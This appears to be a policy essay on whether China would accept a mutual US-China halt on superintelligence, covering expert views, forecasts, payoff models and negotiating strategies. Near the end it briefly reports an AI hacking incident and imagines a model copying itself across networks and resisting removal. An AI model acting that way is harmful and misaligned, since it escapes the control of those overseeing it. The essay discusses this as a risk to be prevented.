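These visitors met people who had chosen to meet them, which probably makes China look more worried than it is. Suppose that one in five Chinese officials and advisers is seriously worried about losing control of AI, and that worried people are four times as likely as the others to meet foreign safety researchers. The share of worried people among those the researchers meet is then

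(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

A visitor could report every conversation accurately and still overestimate the worry by a factor of two and a half.

Official guidance can make Chinese experts sound more or less worried about AI than they are. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent scientists, explains that well-informed people avoid contradicting Party policy in public and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. An adviser who privately wanted a halt would be unwise to say so before the leadership did. But experts have considerable freedom while policy is unsettled, and most of the remarks the essay collects are unlikely to be aimed at foreigners, because they come from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences.

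Translation is another difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who supports "AI safety" may be thinking of social stability or hacking. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

### Chinese scientists on a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. This is close to the halt MIRI proposes, but the statement contains no limits on computing, no inspections and no penalties.

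Two of the statement's Chinese supporters, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined a panel on AI's existential risks at the US Capitol by video on 29 April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a moratorium on new data centres, organised the panel. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that both men had backed the statement, and that there was still no evidence that people could keep superintelligence safe and no practical method for doing so.

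Xue was more cautious. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries and proposed that they develop safety standards and technical protocols together. He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI. He did not mention a ban or a slowdown in his answers. Proposing a treaty to an American senator would have been a bigger commitment than signing a short statement, and as a government adviser, Xue had good reason not to go that far.

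Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, I-AIIG, later published his answers. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) described the event as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars. The institute evidently didn't expect the warning to displease Beijing. In Washington, by contrast, a *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

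Xue is probably the scientist in the table below with the closest ties to policymaking. He chairs an AI governance committee that China's science ministry supports, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts* (2026). He told the panel that Zeng had worked on the committee with him. The committee drew up general principles for AI, and binding laws and regulations followed. The table's entries on Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, and most of the entry on Zhou Bowen, come from Logogram.

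| Scientist | Position | View on slowing or stopping | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua University | Backed the 2025 statement; publicly asks for joint safety standards | Chairs the AI governance committee |
| Zeng Yi | Head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Signed the 2023 pause letter; backed the 2025 statement | Worked on the same committee |
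| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Signed the 2023 letter; in 2025 preferred stronger defences to slower progress | Leads a state-backed laboratory |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Lab | Wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate | Leads a state-backed laboratory and a standards group |
| Zhang Bo | Professor at Tsinghua University | Wants thorough testing and supervision of AI | Former expert on a national technology programme |

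None of the five is a senior political leader, and they don't agree on a ban. Huang compared AI to a spear and said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. He also predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045. A leader who accepted that date would see no need to stop now, whatever he thought of the danger. Zhang has warned about loss of control since before ChatGPT, but he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

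Even Zeng does not oppose superintelligence in principle. He told the panel that a redesigned AI might become "super altruistic" and live alongside people. He also said it might be mathematically impossible to prove any AI completely safe. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how much risk to accept before ending a halt, and the country that felt further behind might accept more.

In an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted by China Daily, Zeng said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, and that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to seek quick success. Zeng also signed the 2023 letter, backed the 2025 statement and sat on the Sanders panel. Because much of the evidence comes from him, Chinese support for a halt looks broader than it is.

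However, the number of Chinese researchers working on the problem is growing. Concordia AI's database records 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to Cognitive Revolution. These researchers could give Beijing the technical advice it would need before signing anything, though most have not said whether they want a treaty.

In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, takes the risk of extinction seriously but stops well short of a ban. He proposes cooperation against malicious users, more academic exchange, and a joint committee of officials and scholars to draw up tests for danger. All of this could help later inspectors, but neither country would have to train a smaller model.

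### Experts who reject or doubt a slowdown

The Chinese commentators who most clearly reject a slowdown are trade researchers, not AI scientists. In the *Global Times* article on Amodei's September proposal, Qi quotes two of them, from different institutes. Li Yong called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi blamed American "zero-sum thinking" but also said that the major economies needed to coordinate. Both were speaking to a nationalist newspaper about American motives, and neither said what China should do if the United States offered to stop as well.

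China's leaders would have a stronger reason to refuse a deal if they were confident of overtaking America. In *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* ("The idiotic logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward"; Fang, 2026), Fang Shimin, a Chinese science writer and critic of the government, describes a video of a conference at Tsinghua. Asked when China would pass the United States in AI, a vice-dean of Peking University's AI school said it would certainly do so within three to five years. He credited central leadership, a national effort and China's large supply of talent. Scientists who depend on state money have an obvious reason to make such predictions. But if Xi hears them often, he may think China's chance of winning is too good to accept parity.

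Fang also writes that China would never allow a debate about AI's dangers like the American one. That is an exaggeration, since a Party newspaper printed Zeng's views and a Party journal has warned about AI's threat to human survival. But Fang may be right that nobody in China could campaign publicly against the government's AI policy, as Americans can against theirs.

Foreign specialists disagree about what Chinese laboratories believe. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts on China and AI. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He said these companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security. A laboratory that expects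 Americans to solve the safety problem has little reason to want a halt, even if it accepts that the problem is real.

jacquesthibs, who follows Chinese discussion of AI safety, has the impression that Chinese companies are now convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. Companies with that view might not mind giving up superintelligence, but they would resist any limit low enough to stop AGI too, as MIRI's would.

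Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubted that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. He said specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to believe that AI could leave a nuclear power permanently helpless. If Beijing's own nuclear experts agree, its leaders have less to gain or lose from the race.

Ordinary Chinese people appear to put little pressure on their leaders to slow AI development. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The newspaper suggests this may be because people in China see useful AI everywhere, including driverless taxis and medical chatbots. But the survey question was not about superintelligence, and someone can like medical chatbots and still want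 to ban it. People in a censored country have also heard less criticism of AI and may be wary of voicing their own.

### What forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project has published one of the few numerical forecasts of a deal. Its members see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt "Plan A (or something like it)", according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. This is the judgement of the small team that wrote the plan, not the result of a survey or forecasting tournament. Supporters of a plan may overestimate its chances, though Kokotajlo doesn't sound optimistic. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

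The phrase "something like it" is vague. It might include a deal with the same ceiling but no kill switches, or one that collapsed after three years, so two forecasters could agree about the future and still give different numbers.

The forecast also combines American and Chinese willingness. A deal requires Washington to make a serious offer before it is too late, and Beijing to accept it, so

P(deal) = P(offer in time) × P(China accepts, if offered)

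Dividing the forecast by the chance of an offer gives the implied chance that China would accept.

| Forecast for a deal | If Washington's chance of offering is 25% | If it is 50% | If it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | China accepts: 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | China accepts: 80% | 40% | 20% |

The team's range is therefore consistent with China almost certainly refusing a deal and with China probably agreeing to one. Because Trump rejects a slowdown, a low forecast may mainly reflect doubts about the United States. It may also reflect how little time negotiators would have, which is only about two years if Kokotajlo's date for automated AI research is right.

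Predictions about summits have the same weakness. In mid-September, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* correctly predicted the result of the Washington summit, but it also reported that both governments had already rejected the idea. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) hedged its prediction by adding "Don't count them out either" to the headline. Washington wasn't offering a deal, so neither prediction could test how Beijing would respond to one.

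A more useful forecast would assume that the offer had been made. Forecasters could, for example, estimate the chance that China would sign within a year if the United States formally proposed an equal, inspected cap on training runs. They could then estimate the same chance for a deal that also froze each country's stock of chips. Comparing the two estimates would show how much they thought parity mattered to Beijing.

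Kokotajlo also puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, whereas the payoff model assumed that a deal would be safe. Reducing the value of a parity deal by 15% lowers it from 34 to about 29. If China expects to lose the race and sees little danger in it, racing is worth only 25.2, so doubts about the plan's safety would not be enough to make it refuse. If China expects an even race at the same level of danger, racing is worth 49.5 and it would still refuse.

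## Pressure, concessions or waiting: the strategic objections

China's answer to an offer would depend partly on what the United States did before making it. American analysts disagree about whether Washington should first weaken China, threaten it, offer it something or slow American AI laboratories. Washington could also wait for an AI accident to frighten both governments.

### Maximum pressure

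McGuire thinks no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking its word. He wants Washington to change both before it negotiates seriously. He would close every route by which Chinese companies get American chips or chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In the meantime, the two governments could discuss safety but not export controls.

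McGuire expects that once the gap is wide and growing, Beijing will see American AI as a profound threat and want even modest limits on it. China would then have little bargaining power, and it would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would help Washington catch it cheating.

The payoff model supports part of McGuire's argument. China refuses a deal that freezes the American lead, worth 22 to China, when it sees little danger and has a 20% chance of winning the race. If pressure halves that chance, racing is worth only 17.1 and China accepts the deal. But McGuire is writing about safety agreements in general and does not propose a halt. He also relies on American AI being good enough to expose cheating, and nobody knows whether models frozen by a halt would be good enough.

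Pressure may provoke China before persuading it. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, warns that China has more incentive to commit sabotage the further behind it feels. McGuire thinks China is more dangerous when it is close behind, because it could use its own AI to threaten the United States. Both may be right, since a wider gap would give China more reason to attack but weaker AI to attack with. However, China would not need frontier AI to bribe an engineer or damage a power line.

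A desperate China might threaten war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens to fight if American development continues. To avoid a war that could become nuclear, Washington accepts a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that American AI is advancing slowly. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. The widening gap leads to a deal in this scenario, but the deal mainly restrains the stronger country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should hold back for its own sake, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even for America.

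Such a war would most likely be over Taiwan. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that chip controls reduce China's incentive to avoid military aggression. One reason might be that Chinese companies that can buy TSMC's chips would lose that supply if a war wrecked its factories. If controls had already cut them off, more of the loss would fall on the United States and its allies. A war would still bring China heavy casualties, sanctions and a risk of nuclear escalation, so access to chips alone is unlikely to determine whether China attacks. But tighter controls would remove one reason for China to avoid war at a time when it had more to fear from American AI.

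Tighter controls would also encourage China to make its own chips. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Beijing has already held up most of the H200s its companies wanted, apparently to help Huawei. Controls on newer chips, and on renting them abroad, would probably hurt China more and add little to its desire for independence.

Washington might not be able to keep up the pressure. In 2025 it allowed H20 chip sales again, which Rhodium Group reads as an implicit admission that China can retaliate, for instance by withholding licences for critical raw materials or opening anti-monopoly investigations. China Books Review expects Beijing to treat stricter chip controls as a breach of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025. If Washington gave up the campaign after six months, China would be angrier but not much further behind.

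Pressure could also make China willing to stop while making the United States less willing. In the payoff model, Washington prefers a parity deal to an even race when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 38%. That threshold rises to 59% if it expects an 80% chance of winning, and to 63% if it expects a 90% chance. If China became weak enough to accept almost any deal, American leaders might see little reason to offer one.

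McGuire's supporters could answer that a small lead makes Americans reckless. The legal website Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance as warning that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the US must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". A two-year lead would make both arguments harder to defend. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead also lets the leader take more precautions without a treaty.

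The United States may already have a large enough lead to negotiate without spending another year widening it. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect a slower America to lose the race misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the Soviet missile lead that many Americans feared in the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist.

### A threat with an offer of parity

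*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, starts from the claim that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. alesziegler also doubts that China would accept a subordinate position, and considers an equal ceiling the most likely alternative to a continuing race.

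Getting China to accept parity takes much less pressure than getting it to accept a frozen US lead. In the payoff model with low danger, a threat has to push China's estimate of its chance of winning below 16% for it to accept a frozen lead, but only below 31% for it to accept parity.

McGuire wants export controls kept out of the talks, so China could not remove them by signing a deal. If Washington instead threatened throttling only if China refused, signing would also give China a way to avoid it. But Beijing would have to believe that Washington would carry out the threat if China refused and drop it if China agreed. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal gives Chinese negotiators good reason to doubt that Washington would drop it.

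How believable the first promise must be depends on how much throttling would hurt China. In an even race with low danger, racing is worth 49.5 points to China and parity 34, a difference of 15.5. If throttling would reduce the value of racing by 25 points, China should sign only if it puts the chance of Washington carrying out the threat above 62%. If the reduction were 50 points, the threshold would be 31%. A severe threat can therefore work even if China half believes it is a bluff, provided that the severity doesn't make the threat less believable.

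Throttling could mean cutting off advanced chips and cloud computing, or restricting trade more widely. Chips are the better target, because China has few substitutes for the best American ones and losing them would directly slow its AI. A wider trade threat could hurt more of China's economy but would also hurt more Americans. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, argues that American trade restrictions since 2018 have done little to change China's course and cost American companies and consumers a great deal.

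That record doesn't show that a narrower threat would fail. Washington has used tariffs and blacklists for many aims, including fewer imports, less technology theft and more American factory jobs. It has not offered to lift them in return for a mutual limit on AI. But China would judge the new threat partly by the old ones, and it has seen Washington retreat when the costs rose.

Chinese officials might also regard the threat as proof that a slowdown is another form of containment. *Global Times* commentators already say this about American pacing proposals, as Qi reported. Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest and writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Separating them would make talks easier to start, but Washington would then have no way to pressure China if Beijing refused every limit.

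AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends reassuring Beijing that the United States does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule, arguing that this could give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions. Washington could offer that reassurance and still threaten China's chip supply if it made clear that it wanted limits on both countries' AI and not a different government in Beijing. American leaders would have to keep to that message, which would be difficult after years of promising to dominate AI.

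### Buying China's agreement

The United States could also offer China something it wants. The most familiar proposal is chips for safety, in which Washington relaxes export controls and China promises stricter safety measures. Such a trade might show whether China wanted safety at all, since it would have to promise those measures to get the chips.

Singer thinks Washington should reject this trade and also calls a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. McGuire objects that China could catch up and then stop cooperating. This is a commitment problem, because China could quickly drop a safety promise after receiving chips that the US government could not easily recover.

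Washington could reduce that risk by renting computing power instead of selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks its promises. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the United States sell chips but keep a fixed lead in compute over China, by tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of chips made in China. That would limit how much any sale strengthened China, but it would also confirm that Washington intended to stay ahead.

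Offering chips may no longer win much from China anyway. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the H200 decision gave China access to chips it did not want, in return for very little. In August 2025 the Trump administration had already let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China if they paid the Treasury 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Trump had first asked for 20%. Washington will find it harder to ask for a safety treaty in exchange for access it has already sold for a share of the revenue.

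A more ambitious concession is shared research. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both governments back a single laboratory, which would be the best in the world. If both had a share in the leading laboratory, neither would have to fear losing to the other. But the laboratory would pool the two countries' talent to advance AI, so it would stop superintelligence only if both governments also agreed on a limit. If the partnership ended, neither country could take back what the other had learned.

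Smaller concessions would risk less. An essay in China Books Review suggests letting a negotiated group of important Chinese companies test their software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and the companies' use of the model would be limited. China would get help defending its banks and networks without getting the model itself, and Washington could end the arrangement if China misused it. The essay also proposes a defensive waiting period whenever a new model crosses an agreed capability threshold. This would give the other country time to fix its software before facing attacks from such a model, and China would owe the United States the same waiting period if it took the lead.

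All these offers run into the dilemma that Friedman identifies in Plan A. The terms that would attract China, such as American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, are also the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by treaty. Verification can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but it cannot settle a dispute over how to divide the benefits.

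In the payoff model, the two countries never both prefer parity when they see little danger, but enough fear of AI can overcome Friedman's dilemma. If the United States expects to win four times out of five, it accepts parity only when the risk of catastrophe is at least 59%. China would accept parity at a lower risk, so in this case the United States is the country that needs convincing.

Friedman doubts that fear would be enough to persuade even Beijing to accept a deal. Plan A's supporters expect Chinese leaders to want one once they understand superintelligence, which Friedman calls an "awakening" theory of politics. But Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreign inspectors can examine, because they value their independence more than shared research.

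Friedman also questions whether either country could carry out Plan A, which requires each to be able to direct industry and support independent oversight. China can direct companies, land and electricity towards a national project, but it is badly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military-linked work. The United States has better auditors and stronger courts, but less power to reorganise a private industry quickly.

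According to Friedman, even the plan's supporters estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If every such failure left China second, a parity deal would be worth 25.6 to China in the payoff model, against 25.2 for racing with a 20% chance of winning. China would be almost indifferent, so a small benefit or insult could determine whether it accepted.

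Many Americans would object that any such deal gives up their lead. During a pause that held both countries to the same limit on AI capabilities, Chinese laboratories could build models as good as the best American ones. If the deal then collapsed, many more laboratories would be within reach of superintelligence than when it began. Supporters can reply that the lead also disappears if China catches up in the race, and that it is better used to make AI safer than to reach a dangerous system first. That reply depends on safety research succeeding during the pause, because if it fails, the United States will have given up its lead in exchange for a delay.

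Friedman would start with narrower exchanges, such as notifications, limited visits to civilian data centres, and partial relief from export controls that Washington could later reimpose. He also wants third parties to settle disputes and each country to have domestic laws that would survive a change of leader. These steps would let each side test the other without risking much, but they might take so long that superintelligence is built first.

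### Slowing American laboratories first

The United States could begin without China by slowing its own companies. Opponents call this unilateral restraint, and according to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. The best reply is that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones that slowing the American laboratories would slow the Chinese ones too.

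Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project gives some support to this idea. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need roughly 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, according to Gan. In a simplified version of Gan's model, the ratio between these two periods shows how much a follower learns from the leader:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where *u* is the follower's progress from the leader's work divided by its progress from its own research. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would have *u* = 0 and would catch up in exactly the length of its lag. If the lag is eight months and the catch-up time 12, the follower gets 58% of its progress from the leader. If the lag is four months, it gets 94%.

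These percentages depend on the 12-month estimate, which is a judgement, not a measurement. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, Washington could slow AI worldwide without a treaty. But it admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and calls for someone to measure how much of each new foreign model depends on American ones. It also notes that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American companies now use.

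American companies could slow their releases while continuing to advance in private. As mtslive points out, this would preserve the American lead by depriving followers of models to copy. But it would do little to prevent superintelligence, because the most dangerous work could continue inside the laboratories. Limiting private research as well would reduce that danger but let followers catch up.

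Modest safety rules would barely reduce the US lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety regulation would affect the race so little that it is unclear which country it would help. That may be true of tests and reporting requirements, but not of a long pause.

Gan's results show that the design of a domestic rule matters a lot when China keeps racing. The table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe under several American policies. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field, while in the last, both countries continue until each reaches that level.

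| What American laboratories do while China races | If the first arrival ends the danger | If both countries continue |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and work on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Put 5% of compute into stronger AI and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slow down whenever monthly risk exceeds a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

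If the first arrival ends the danger, the last two policies make American AI safer but the world more dangerous. They slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its models are most capable, so China draws close just when both countries' AI is most dangerous. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is similar in kind to the last policy. Gan's figures cannot predict the effect of Amodei's proposal, because they come from a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe from American AI alone, but they are a reason for Washington to spread delays over the whole period instead of saving them for the end.

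The last column shows a problem with every domestic rule. If China's AI remains dangerous after American AI becomes safe, a 12-month American pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. American restraint would help much more if China adopted American safety research, or if American AI could somehow protect the world from Chinese accidents. If neither happens, the United States still needs an agreement.

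Domestic limits might make such an agreement easier to get. They would counter the *Global Times* claim that American companies would never really slow down, and partly meet the demand, reported by China's state broadcaster, for rules that bind firms such as Anthropic. They would also show that Washington is willing to give something up, when so far it has asked China to trust its intentions. But if China gets American restraint without giving anything in return, it may see no reason to sign. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported in July that while American AI employees were asking for a slower race, China had spent the year closing the gap and building a rival governance body.

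Washington could deal with this by setting an end date. American companies might slow down for six months and extend the slowdown only if China accepted the same limits. In Gan's main scenario, China would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped completely, so a six-month slowdown would shrink the US lead without ending it.

### Waiting for a shock

If neither government will act now, an accident might change their minds. McGuire compares relying on this to waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis, and rejects it because it bets American security on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus". Waiting still has some appeal, since leaders who won't give up a possible decisive advantage while the danger is theoretical might do so after an accident.

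OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, and mtslive describes a widespread sense that this was a "warning shot". Within two months, American executives called for a slowdown, but the American and Chinese governments agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for incidents. An accident without much visible damage was evidently not enough to bring about a deal.

Greater damage would not necessarily lead to a halt. If terrorists used a downloaded model to make a biological weapon, both governments would probably restrict open models and cooperate against terrorists, while continuing to build stronger AI in secure laboratories. If an American AI agent shut down part of China's power grid, Beijing might suspect an attack and speed up its own AI development. If AI traders caused a market crash, the natural response would be new rules for banks.

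The most useful accident would harm both countries but be mild enough for people to recover from, and neither country could reasonably blame the other for it. Investigators would have to show that the AI had pursued a goal of its own and that ordinary security measures could not have stopped it. For instance, a model might copy itself through Chinese and American networks and resist both governments' attempts to remove it. Such an accident would give leaders in Washington and Beijing the same reason to fear more capable systems.

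An accident like that may not come in time. Suppose that useful accidents occur at a rate *a* per year and irreversible catastrophes at a rate *c*, and that governments have *T* years before superintelligence. The chance that a useful accident comes first is

P = [a / (a + c)] × (1 − e^(−(a + c)T))

With *a* at 0.2, *c* at 0.05 and *T* at three years, a useful accident comes first 42% of the time and a catastrophe 11% of the time. In the remaining 47%, neither happens before superintelligence. If the two governments would agree to a halt after one in three useful accidents, waiting leads to a halt only 14% of the time. The rates are invented, but under any plausible rates a government that waits needs luck in both the timing of the accident and the response to it.

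A shock would be more useful to governments that had already done the groundwork for a deal, as the test ban negotiators had before the Cuban missile crisis. mtslive does not support an immediate global slowdown but thinks there is a strong case for building the tools to pace AI before anyone needs them. Washington and Beijing could develop inspection equipment and draft a treaty without committing to use either. After an accident, they would have a draft to negotiate and a way to check compliance.

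### If China's refusal is certain, or only likely

If Washington knew that China would refuse every halt, it would have no reason to offer chips, research or parity in exchange for one, or to threaten throttling to get China to sign. Export controls could still be worthwhile because they would give the United States more time to make its own AI safe, but Washington would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of sabotage or war.

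Better security at American laboratories might provide more time than chip controls. In Gan's model, China catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity extends that to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from American work extends it to 14.9. If the United States used all the extra time to pause and work on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 24% with slower capacity growth, or to 18% with slower learning, assuming that the danger ends once the first country reaches superintelligence.

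A temporary American slowdown would also still make sense if it ended before China caught up. So would cooperation that required no halt. Singer proposes that the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks, without sharing their methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data or any dangerous biological knowledge. He notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. China could find such cooperation useful even if it intended to keep racing to build superintelligence.

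If China's refusal is only likely, an offer can be worth making even at long odds. Suppose that a mutual halt would be worth 20 points more to Washington than racing, and that China accepts with probability *q*. An approach that costs *c* points if China refuses is worth trying when

q > c / (20 + c)

A formal offer of parity might lose Washington one point through embarrassment and delay, so Washington should make it if China is more than 5% likely to accept. If a failed throttling threat would lose five points in trade, the chance of acceptance has to be above 20%. If Washington delivered chips first and lost eight points when China kept them and refused the deal, the chance would have to be above 29%. These point values are guesses, but a concession that takes effect only after China signs will always be less risky than the same concession made in advance.

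This favours asking first, then threatening, and making irreversible concessions only after that. It counts against McGuire's order, in which the United States spends a year or more tightening controls before it seeks a real agreement. If China would have accepted parity at the start, that year would needlessly bring both countries closer to superintelligence. McGuire's order is better if China would refuse parity now but accept a worse deal later, and if Washington would still want a deal by then.
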